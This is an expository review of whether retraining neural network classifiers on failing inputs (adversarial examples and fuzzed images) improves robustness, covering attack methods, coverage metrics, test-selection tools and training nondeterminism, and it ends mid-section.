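# Does Retraining a Neural Network on Its Failures Make It More Robust?

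## Fixing a program and retraining a network

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers called weights. When a test exposes a wrong output, engineers usually add the failing input, labelled with the right answer, to the training data and train the network again. They seldom look for the weights responsible. Software engineers test and correct ordinary programs in a similar cycle, and researchers who test networks have borrowed many of their methods. These researchers have also borrowed the expectation that a system gets better each time someone finds and corrects a failure, but that expectation needs separate evidence for networks.

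### How a classifier learns

Most experiments on this subject use classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel, produces a score for each class, and answers with the highest-scoring class. Layers of simple units (neurons) connect the input to the output. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Everything the network has learned is stored in the weights, and no line of code contains the rule for recognising a cat.

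Training chooses the weights by means of a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on an example. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If p is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1; if p is 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. Gradient descent then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

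θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(θ, x, y)

Here θ is all the weights together, x is the input, y is its correct label, L is the loss and η is the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, each time using only a small batch of examples. As a side effect, each step can also change the network's answers on other inputs. This is often helpful, since it is how a network becomes able to handle pictures that were not in its training data.

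### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this side effect leaves strange gaps. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would alter the network's answer. For every network and every image they studied, they found one that a person could hardly see. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

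Random damage to images causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes do, so poor image quality alone does not explain the failures. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that the digits were barely readable, and about half still received the right label. Adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

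The original search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the same loss as training does, but holds the weights fixed and asks how the loss responds to each pixel:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

FGSM moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Such a small change can matter because its effects add up across pixels. This is easiest to see in a network with one layer, whose score is the weighted sum w·x. Moving each of n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with weights of average size 1, a shift of 0.01 per pixel, too small to notice, raises the score by 7.84. Goodfellow and colleagues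 argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for small changes to add up in the same way. With ε at 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, FGSM made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, compared with about 1% of the unaltered digits.

FGSM takes one step in a direction that is exactly right only at the starting point. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) makes the point that its inventors built it for speed and not to find the best attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

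x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x^t, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π moves the image back to the nearest permitted one whenever a step goes too far. PGD often starts from a random point near the original image, and an attacker can run it repeatedly from different starts. A network may withstand FGSM and still fail against PGD, so a claim of robustness has to name the attack.

### What "robust" measures

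It also has to specify which changes count. A threat model is the set of changes that an attacker may make, together with what the attacker knows. For images, the allowed changes are usually those that keep the picture within a distance ε of the original. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Under the L∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any one pixel, so a budget of 0.031 allows each pixel to move by about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Under the L2 norm, the distance is the straight-line length of the whole change, which allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay the same. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks because they need the network's weights to compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

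Local robustness is a property of a network at one input. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses a definition from earlier work, in which a network is locally robust at x if it gives every input within a chosen distance of x the same label as x. The label does not have to be correct, so a network that called every picture a cat would be locally robust everywhere. Proving local robustness takes a lot of computation, and the proof methods Dong and colleagues surveyed did not scale to the large networks of the time.

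In practice, therefore, researchers mostly report two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Robust accuracy is an upper limit because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed, so testing with a weak attack makes any network look robust.

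Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how far this had distorted published results. One cause they found was a simple rounding problem. When a network is extremely confident, the computed probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein took a published network with this problem, against which PGD had been nearly useless, and divided all its scores by a constant. This did not change any of the network's answers, but it allowed PGD to work.

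Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one maximising the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box search that does not use gradients. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack is still widely used; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and gives its fixed settings and variety of attacks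 as the reasons.

### Three procedures under one name

"Retraining" covers at least three procedures, and results for one need not hold for another.

An engineer can discard the old weights, add the failing inputs to the training set and train again from different random weights. The new network then shares only its design and most of its training data with the old one. Alternatively, the engineer can fine-tune the old network by continuing to train its existing weights, either on the failing inputs alone or on a mixture of old and new data. Fine-tuning takes less computation and usually produces a network closer to the old one, although it does not guarantee this closeness. In both cases, the failing inputs may be adversarial examples computed once against the old weights. Adding a fixed set of these examples to the training data is called adversarial augmentation.

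Adversarial training differs in kind because the failing inputs change as the network does. At every step, the procedure attacks the current network and trains it on the results, so a network that has learned to handle earlier attacks faces new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as continually renewing the supply of adversarial examples so that they remain effective against the current version of the model. This takes more computation because each training step includes an attack, and a ten-step PGD attack needs ten extra gradient calculations.

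The earliest experiment in feeding adversarial examples back into training falls somewhere between these. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it, and mixed it with the MNIST training set. Their small network had an error rate below 1.2% on test digits, compared with 1.6% for a comparable network trained without the pool. They saw the gain only when they also generated adversarial changes to the outputs of the inner layers. They measured error on unmodified digits, so the result does not show whether the network became harder to attack.

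### The software analogy

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to change how Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so if someone has stored the password as a number, the code must convert it first. Suppose a programmer forgets the conversion. A test with a numeric password fails, and the programmer traces the failure to the line that passes the password on, adds the conversion, and reruns the test, which now passes. The programmer then runs Django's other tests to check that nothing else has broken.

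Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, compared this workflow with the one for networks. They wrote that fixing the bugs found by testing is sure to improve a program's quality, provided that the fixes do not often introduce new bugs. With a network, nobody can judge how useful a failing test is until retraining is over. The confidence about programs rests on four premises, each of which holds less well for networks.

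The first is that a failing test leads to a fault, which in the Django case is a line of code. A misclassified image is just as definite a failure, but tracing the calculation backwards leads to practically every weight in the network. Looking at individual neurons doesn't obviously narrow the search either. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activate a random mixture of neurons are as easy to interpret as those that most strongly activate a single neuron. They also found that many adversarial examples made for one network fool another trained on entirely different images. A mistake that two separately trained networks share probably comes partly from the data or the training method, and in that case no particular weight is the cause.

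The second premise is that the fix is local. Adding a conversion to one line of Django can affect only the code that uses that line. In a network, every input uses the same weights, so changing them to correct one input can change the results for others. For example, a model with two weights might score an input by the weighted sum of its two numbers and label it positive if the score is above zero. With weights (1, 1), the input (1, −2), which should be positive, scores 1 − 2 = −1. A simple correction is to add the input to the weights, which amounts to one large step of gradient descent on this example. The weights become (2, −1) and the score becomes 2 + 2 = 4, which is right. But the input (0.5, 2), which should also be positive, is now misclassified, because its score falls from 2.5 to 1 − 2 = −1.

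The size of the damage can be calculated. Adding an input x to the weights changes the score of any other input z by x·z, the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Here that is 0.5 − 4 = −3.5. The correction leaves the score of z unchanged only if the sum is zero.

A smaller correction would have worked better. Adding half of the failing input gives weights (1.5, 0), which correctly classify both inputs as positive. Retraining on old and new data together has roughly this effect, because the old examples limit the correction. But they can protect only inputs that resemble those in the training set. A third positive input, (−0.2, 1), which was classified correctly at the start but was not in the training set, is now misclassified.

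| Input (each should score above 0) | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (2, −1) | Weights (1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| (0.5, 2) | 2.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| (−0.2, 1) | 0.8 | −1.4 | −0.3 |

Some weights, such as (1.3, 0.4), suit all three inputs, but the first two examples give no reason to prefer them. A real network has millions of weights or more, which gives it much more room to correct one answer without disturbing others. So the example shows how a correction can do harm elsewhere, but not how often it does. Dong and colleagues thought the disturbance could be large enough to make a retrained network "like a new model".

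The third premise is that the test passes afterwards for the right reason. A programmer who has added the conversion knows why the numeric password now works. Retraining lowers the loss on the failing input, so the network will very probably get that input right even if it has learned nothing that helps with other inputs. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) concludes that rerunning the tests used in retraining is a poor measure of robustness and may well mislead, because the network can memorise them. Engineers therefore need a separate set of adversarial inputs not used in the retraining.

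Finally, a programmer reruns the regression suite, a collection of older tests, after each change. Each test checks a particular behaviour, and a single failure is a reason to stop. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is its test set, but engineers usually reduce the results to one percentage. If retraining corrects the classifier's answers on a hundred images and introduces errors on a hundred others (negative flips), that percentage stays the same. Adversarial examples are also harder to reuse as tests. A numeric password tests next year's Django as well as this year's, whereas an adversarial example is tailored to one set of weights. Once those weights change, an attacker can compute a new example, so the stored one no longer tests an attack that a competent attacker would use.

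### A difference of degree

Fixing ordinary software can also introduce new bugs. When a change to a program breaks a feature that used to work, programmers call it a regression bug, and *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) lists bug fixes among the causes. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and had affected users. For bugs in code that runs several tasks at once, 39% of fixes were incorrect. Developers who had never touched the relevant files before wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. Operating systems are hard to repair, and these rates may not apply to simpler programs, but they show that the second premise does not always hold, even in software.

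The third premise has exceptions too. Django's original test for the password change used only a text password, and 25 patches by AI coding systems passed it without the conversion. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for a whole benchmark of such repairs, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct if it does what the software's users need. It also asks evaluators to report separately whether a patch removes the original failure and whether it preserves what worked before, since a patch can do one without the other. Both distinctions apply unchanged to retrained networks.

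Programmers do have one advantage, since they can read a change, work out which parts of the program depend on it, and focus their tests on those parts. Someone who retrains a network gets new weights and must run experiments to find out how the network's behavior has changed.

### More robust to what?

The question of whether retraining makes a network more robust is therefore incomplete, and published answers often disagree because they fill in the missing parts differently. One missing part is what the network should withstand. It might be the failing inputs themselves, new inputs from the same testing method, a stronger attack within the same budget, or kinds of changes that never appeared in training. For a network that plays a game, it might be an opponent who has studied the retrained version.

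A rise in accuracy on stored failures is weak evidence that retraining has made a network more robust. A rise in accuracy on unseen inputs, under attacks computed against the retrained weights, is much stronger evidence, especially if the attacks are adaptive, meaning that someone designed or trained them against this particular network and its defences.

Retraining also takes computing time, and it can lower clean accuracy and make the network wrong on inputs it used to get right. Gaining ten points of robust accuracy while losing five points of clean accuracy may be worthwhile for a system under constant attack, but may not be for one that is seldom attacked.

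## Feeding failing inputs back into training

Software engineering researchers have automated the cycle of testing and retraining in many ways since 2017. Much of their work has focused on choosing which failing inputs to keep, because a network usually fails on far more altered inputs than an engineer can add to the training data.

### The test-and-retrain loop

The loop starts from seeds, which are ordinary inputs with known correct answers, often images from the training set. A program alters each seed, either with an attack such as PGD or with changes such as rotation, blurring and dimming. Software engineers call the second approach fuzzing when the program makes many partly random changes and builds on the promising ones. To find these, the program runs the network on each altered image and computes a measure of how useful the image is as a test. Images that score well become seeds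 for further changes. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers on one version of this loop. They describe it as running until the measure reaches a target or the computing budget runs out.

Altered images usually need no new labelling, because each keeps the label of its seed. This only works if the picture still shows the same thing. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, and training on it as a 6 would teach the network a mistake. Testing tools therefore limit the changes. In *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Gao, Saha and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to a tenth of the image's size. If testers collect new photographs instead, people have to label them, and how to choose which ones to label is a separate research topic.

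The engineer then selects some of the failures, since adding too many adversarial examples lowers clean accuracy. According to Wang and colleagues, who introduced the testing tool Clover in *Context-Aware Fuzzing*, experimenters either limit the additions to about 10% of the training set or check that clean accuracy changes by no more than 1%. The engineer next retrains the network on the old data plus the selected failures, starting from fresh weights or the existing ones, and then tests the new network.

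### What a retest can show

Since a network can memorise the failures added to its training data, testers check it on a separate set of adversarial examples. The results can still be misleading if the attacker computed those examples using the weights from before retraining. For example, the two-weight classifier used earlier labels an input positive if its score is above zero. With weights (1, 1), the positive input (0.3, 0.1) scores 0.4. An attacker who may change each number by up to 0.25 can lower both by that amount to get (0.05, −0.15), which scores −0.1, so the attack succeeds.

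Suppose an engineer corrects the classifier by adding a multiple of this failing input to the weights. Adding five times the input gives weights (1.25, 0.25), and adding ten times gives (1.5, −0.5).

| Score (should be above 0) | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1.25, 0.25) | Weights (1.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stored failing input | −0.1 | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| Worst input for these weights | −0.1 | 0.025 | −0.1 |

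Both corrected classifiers pass the stored test. The one with weights (1.5, −0.5) passes by a wider margin, but it is exactly as easy to fool as the original, because the attacker only has to raise the second number instead of lowering it, which gives (0.05, 0.35). With weights (1.25, 0.25), no permitted change to this input fools the classifier. Passing the stored test therefore doesn't show whether the classifier has really improved or its weakness has only moved. The same could be true of passing a thousand stored tests computed against the old weights.

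A convincing test therefore needs unseen inputs and new attacks on the retrained weights. If an experimenter has only stored attacks, it helps to train another copy for just as long without the failing inputs and give it the same test as a control, because some stored attacks will stop working after any change to the weights. Rotations and brightness changes are less of a problem, since nobody designs them around a particular set of weights. An experimenter can apply the same range of them to every network, using images that none of the networks has seen.

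### Neuron coverage

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. If no test runs a line, a bug in that line will stay hidden. In 2017 Pei and colleagues applied the idea to networks in a tool called DeepXplore. They replaced lines with neurons and defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

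NC(T, t) = |{n : f(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

where T is the set of test inputs, N is the set of all neurons, f(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, and t is a threshold that the tester chooses. The choice matters a great deal. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give the example of a six-neuron network in which the coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

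DeepXplore altered images to both activate new neurons and make several networks trained for the same task disagree. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong. Pei and colleagues expected coverage to help for the same reason programmers do. A neuron that no test has activated might affect behaviour that nobody has checked, so activating it might expose new kinds of error. Retraining on more varied errors should then correct more of the network's behaviour.

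Later researchers found the measure too coarse and refined it. DeepGauge, another testing tool, records the range of outputs that each neuron produces on the training data. Its k-multisection coverage divides that range into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs beyond either end of the range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above the top. Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. Another measure, surprise adequacy, compares the pattern of activity on a test input with the patterns seen in training.

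The analogy with code had weaknesses from the start. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite evidence that even code coverage may be a poor indicator of how many defects a set of tests finds. Dong and colleagues cite a result in which a small number of inputs reached high neuron coverage, so high coverage may be too easy to reach to mean much. Wang and colleagues, who developed RobOT, noted that the DeepXplore experiments and several later ones judged retrained networks by their accuracy on a validation set and did not measure robustness.

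### Does coverage predict the gain?

Dong and colleagues tested the expectation on 100 networks. They began with 25 seed networks, 14 trained on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The designs ranged from LeNet, a small early network for reading digits, to ResNet-101, which has about a hundred layers. The researchers attacked each seed network with FGSM and two slower methods, JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack. JSMA changes the few pixels that most influence the answer, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that produces a confident mistake.

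They ran each attack three times with different settings, pooled the successful examples, added them to the original training data and retrained. Doing this separately for each attack produced 75 retrained networks. They write that they "retrain the original model", which could mean that training continued from the old weights or started afresh. The whole experiment took more than 6,100 hours on graphics processors.

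Dong and colleagues calculated 25 measures for these networks. Eight were for coverage, two were for robustness, and the other 15 described the attacks or compared each retrained network with its original. The two robustness measures were the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant, and neither involved attacking the retrained network. The CLEVER score is a statistical estimate of the distance around an input within which no change alters the answer. The Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how far the output can move for a given change in the input. Dong and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the limits for each layer, so it depends only on the weights. In a fully connected layer, the limit is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one neuron.

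They compared the measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which considers every pair of networks and checks whether two measures put the pair in the same order:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Ties aside, C is the number of pairs that have the same order under both measures, and D is the number that have opposite orders. The result is 1 if the measures always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

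Dong and colleagues found that networks did not tend to gain more robustness when their adversarial examples added more coverage, as they should have if coverage were a good guide to useful tests. This held for every kind of coverage on both datasets. The only significant relationship was negative, with larger increases in top-k coverage on CIFAR10 going with smaller increases in the CLEVER score. Across all the networks, retrained or not, higher neuron coverage on the ordinary test images also went with slightly lower CLEVER scores, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29.

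On CIFAR10, robustness rose more when the retrained network better preserved the original's behaviour. The correlation was moderate for two measures, the change in clean accuracy and the share of test images that retraining corrected. Both measures capture more than preservation, and a training run that went well could improve them as well as robustness. The correlation did not appear on MNIST.

These results address whether coverage predicts the gain from retraining, but don't establish whether retraining helps on average. Even if all 75 networks had become more robust, the correlations would look the same as long as the size of each gain was unrelated to coverage. A weak relationship could also have gone undetected with only 42 retrained networks on MNIST and 33 on CIFAR10. The choice of networks matters as well, since GoogLeNet, which has unusually wide layers, often gave the opposite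 correlations to LeNet and VGG.

Dong and colleagues asked readers to treat their "like a new model" explanation with caution. Their experiment cannot confirm it, because it cannot separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the effect of training again. To do that, they would have had to retrain a network without the examples as well.

### Building up coverage in stages

In a 2020 experiment that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, Yan and colleagues divided the training data into portions and ran DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer, on each in turn. They kept an altered image only if the network misclassified it and it activated neurons that no earlier image had. This gave a series of training sets, each containing the previous one and covering more of the network. They retrained the original network on each set. None of their quality measures improved steadily from one set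 to the next.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the addition of a larger network and a collection of higher-resolution satellite images, and got the same result. They also made the procedure more like real development by testing the latest retrained network in each round instead of the original one.

In their most informative comparison, Yang and colleagues retrained some networks on failing images that raised coverage and others on failing images that did not. If coverage identified valuable tests, the images that raised it should have produced better networks. They found no significant difference on any of 11 measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. This does not prove that the two kinds of image are equally useful, but the comparison gave testers no evidence of a benefit that would justify the extra computation.

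The retrained networks had significantly lower clean accuracy than the originals, and retraining with FGSM and PGD did not protect them against DeepHunter's images.

Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether higher coverage makes a set of tests better, but did not study retraining. They modified PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack to raise coverage while searching for errors, by spreading activity more evenly across the neurons in a layer. They used these attacks to generate 2,095 test sets, containing over 200,000 images in total, for eight networks, two of which predicted steering angles for cars.

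Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. Coverage correlated negatively with naturalness in 44 results and had a strong positive correlation in one. In 21 results, higher coverage came with a less even spread of predicted classes. An attack that has to raise coverage within a fixed perturbation budget has less freedom to cause errors, which may partly explain these results. Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against making coverage the goal when generating tests, but they did not call it useless.

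### Choosing tests by loss

Coverage may have been the wrong guide for choosing retraining inputs. RobOT's developers instead used a measure based on the loss. They borrowed the idea from adversarial training, which trains a network on the most damaging permitted version of each image that an attack can find. They reasoned that a failing input close to this worst case should teach the network more than one that barely fails.

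Raw losses are hard to compare across seeds, because some images reach a high loss much more easily than others. RobOT therefore estimates how much further the loss could still rise:

c(x′) = max (x − x′) · g

Here x′ is the altered input, g is the gradient of the loss at x′, and the maximum covers every x within the perturbation budget ε of the original input x₀. The product (x − x′) · g approximates the change in loss from moving x′ to x. The developers call c the first-order loss, a confusing name because a low value marks a strong attack, with little room left for the loss to grow. Under the L∞ norm the maximum has an exact form:

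c(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x₀) · g

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. Suppose an image has two pixels, ε is 0.1 and g is (3, −4). The first term is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. If the attack has so far only raised the first pixel by 0.1, the second term is 0.3 and c is 0.4. Lowering the second pixel by 0.1 as well brings c to zero.

Many testing tools limit changes by the L2 norm instead, and for these RobOT uses the shorter formula c(x′) = ε‖g‖₂. This omits the term for the distance already covered, so it reflects only how steep the loss is at x′. The worst permitted input often lies at the edge of the permitted region, where the loss would still rise steeply if the attack could go further. The shorter formula can give a large value there, even though the full one gives zero. A low value can also come from a flat region where the loss is low, so the measure is most useful for comparing inputs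 that already fail.

One of RobOT's selection rules takes inputs with the highest and lowest values, and the other samples evenly across the range. The developers then fine-tuned the existing networks for 10 more epochs (passes through the training data), or 40 on CIFAR10. To compare RobOT with ADAPT, a coverage-guided fuzzer, they gave each 20 minutes to generate tests. The gains below are in accuracy on adversarial examples made with FGSM and PGD.

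| Dataset | Gain with RobOT | Gain with ADAPT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 68.0% | 54.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 69.0% | 27.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR10 (objects and animals) | 27.4% | 20.5% |
| Average | 51.1% | 34.2% |

RobOT did better on all four datasets while generating fewer tests, an average of 13,667 against 17,864. Without the clothing images, its average advantage falls from about 17 points to 9. Retraining lowered clean accuracy only slightly. When the developers added a tenth of the tests generated by attacks, clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points on SVHN and by less than 0.3 points on each of the other datasets.

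The results are less convincing because of how they measured the gains. Their formal definition of robustness requires attacking each network afresh, but they describe building one validation set per dataset from FGSM and PGD examples and scoring the networks on it. The Clover study also understands these examples to come from attacks on the original network. The table therefore shows that retraining corrected many unseen failures of the original network, but not how well the retrained networks would have resisted new attacks. The two-weight classifier above passed its stored test but failed against new attacks.

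The RobOT paper reports one harder test, in which networks retrained on FGSM and PGD examples classified failing images from DeepXplore, ADAPT and a third coverage-guided tool, DLFuzz. Their accuracy was lower than on the attack examples by an average of 19, 23 and 26 points respectively. On CIFAR10 the retrained networks got only 14% to 19% of these images right.

Later work also cast doubt on the loss measure. When Clover's developers chose failing inputs at random from the same pool, they got about the same improvement as with RobOT's even sampling. They also quote Chen and colleagues, who extended RobOT and found that random selection did "surprisingly well in some cases". So RobOT's lead over ADAPT may come more from the kind of failing input it generates than from how it chooses among them.

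Clover instead uses contextual confidence, the average probability that the network gives to the wrong label across several slightly different copies of a failing input. If three copies give 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, the average is 0.57, so Clover would rank that input below one that averages 0.82. The idea is that a mistake shared by similar inputs is more worth correcting than an isolated one. Selecting tests this way increased the gain by 11% to 18% compared with random selection. But the gain is the difference between the old and new networks' accuracy on a single set of adversarial examples, so the results share RobOT's main limitation.

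Their experiments also show that a network isn't necessarily robust just because a testing tool finds few failures. On networks that had already undergone adversarial training, RobOT generated far fewer failing inputs than before, but Clover found about nine times as many as RobOT.

### Rotated, darkened and damaged images

Retraining has stronger support when the failures come from natural changes. Gao and colleagues tested 15 networks on five datasets, counting a test image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every tested combination of rotation, shift and shear (slanting the image sideways). With ordinary training, average clean accuracy was 92%, but robust accuracy was only 5%.

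They then found the variant of each training image with the highest loss, added it to the training data, and fine-tuned for five epochs. This is the test-and-retrain loop with a fixed set of failures. They compared this method with their own tool, Sensei, which works during the initial training, so it is not retraining. In every epoch after the first, Sensei creates about ten new variants of each image by combining and modifying earlier ones, and trains on the one with the highest loss.

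| Dataset | Ordinary training | Retraining on a fixed set | Sensei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 2.0% | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| Clothing | 0.2% | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 1.4% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| Faces | 28.7% | 70.2% | 81.8% |
| House numbers | 0.6% | 68.3% | 80.2% |

Memorisation cannot explain these gains, because the test images were not used in training. A network also could not pass by moving its weakness to another angle within the tested range, because it had to get every variant right. Retraining on a fixed set clearly worked, and Sensei worked better. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because networks trained with Sensei saw altered images almost from the beginning, while the retrained networks saw them for only five epochs.

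Much of the improvement came from training on randomly chosen variants, without searching for failures. This raised the average robust accuracy from 5% to 66%, and Sensei's search for the worst variants raised it to 80%. Sensei also increased clean accuracy on four of the five datasets but reduced it on the clothing images, from 92.8% to 89.5%.

Gao and colleagues also ran Sensei guided by neuron coverage instead of loss. Robust accuracy stayed within one point of the loss-guided version on four datasets and fell by three points on the traffic-sign dataset, while training took 50% longer. This is compatible with Dong's findings. Training on inputs chosen for their coverage can make a network much more robust even if coverage contributes little to the improvement.

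Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, studied finding people in photographs of crowds rather than classifying small pictures. They used YOLOv3, a network that draws a box around each object it detects, and scored it by mean average precision, which penalises missed people and false detections. They held back 5,000 of the 15,000 training images for testing. An altered image counted as a bug if the network's score on it was at most 60% of its score on the original, or at most 30% in a stricter version. They added the bugs to the other 10,000 images and retrained the network with the same procedure as before.

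Retraining on images with natural changes, such as altered contrast and scale, raised the score on corrupted test images by an average of 37%. The same networks improved by 61% on adversarial images, although they had not trained on any. Requiring a bug to increase neuron coverage did not help.

Part of this was a general improvement. The score on clean images also rose, by 26%, probably because the retrained networks had seen new scenes. Pavlitskaya and colleagues added both the original and altered versions of each buggy image to the training data, and they reported no control trained on the same number of extra clean images. A fairer measure is the share of its clean score that a network keeps on harder images. For corrupted images, this share rose modestly, from 58% to about 64%. For adversarial images, it rose from 66% to about 84%, but that test seems to have used a single set of images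 made before retraining.

### What testers usually measure

Most experiments in this field still don't include retraining. A survey by Guo and colleagues of papers up to April 2025 lists 36 studies that judged a coverage-guided tool by the number or share of failing inputs it generated. Only 19 retrained a network on the results. Most of the research used image datasets and small or older networks, and LeNet appeared in 50 studies. Guo and colleagues found no agreed way to evaluate coverage measures, and they list just two studies that tracked robustness as inputs that raised coverage were added to the training data.

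Counting failures takes much less computation than retraining, but it can rank tools in the wrong order. In the RobOT comparison, ADAPT generated about 30% more tests than RobOT in the same time, but the networks retrained on ADAPT's tests improved less on every dataset.

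## How much else changes when a network is retrained

Dong and colleagues suspected that retraining produces something "like a new model", but they had no control to test this. Other researchers have in effect run one by training the same network many times on the same data. The resulting networks differ a good deal even without added failing inputs, so an engineer has to allow for these differences before attributing any change to the failing inputs.

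### Training the same network twice

Training starts from random weights and presents the training images in random order. Many procedures also alter each image at random, for example by flipping it left to right. The hardware adds further variation because graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest. Each addition rounds its result, so a different order gives a slightly different total.

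Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured these sources separately. For each one, they trained a 14-layer network 100 times on CIFAR10, varying that source and holding the rest fixed. The networks were about 90% accurate.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
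| Initial weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Order of the training data | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Random changes to the images | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Rounding in the graphics library | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |

Two networks with almost the same accuracy gave different answers on about one image in ten, and it hardly mattered what had varied between them. For the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one such pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after one epoch and by more than 10 points after three, although the final difference was only about 0.1. Training amplifies any difference between two runs, however small, which may be why every source of variation has a similar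 effect. But in models with no hidden layers, changing one bit did not alter any test answers.

To isolate the effect of the failing inputs, an experimenter has to train several networks with them and several without, then compare the groups. Fixing the random seed (the number from which the computer generates its random choices) makes a run easier to repeat, but it doesn't make one network of each kind enough. Adding even one image changes the weights by far more than one bit, so two networks trained from the same seed would drift apart whether or not the added images were ones the network had failed on.

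The amount of disagreement depends on the task and on when the runs diverge. On MNIST, where the networks were about 99% accurate, two runs disagreed on 0.56% of the digits. When Summers and Dinneen kept the runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the runs differed from the start, but the variation gradually shrank as they introduced the randomness later. Fine-tuning, which starts after training has finished, might therefore change a network less than training from scratch.

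### Many networks fit the same data

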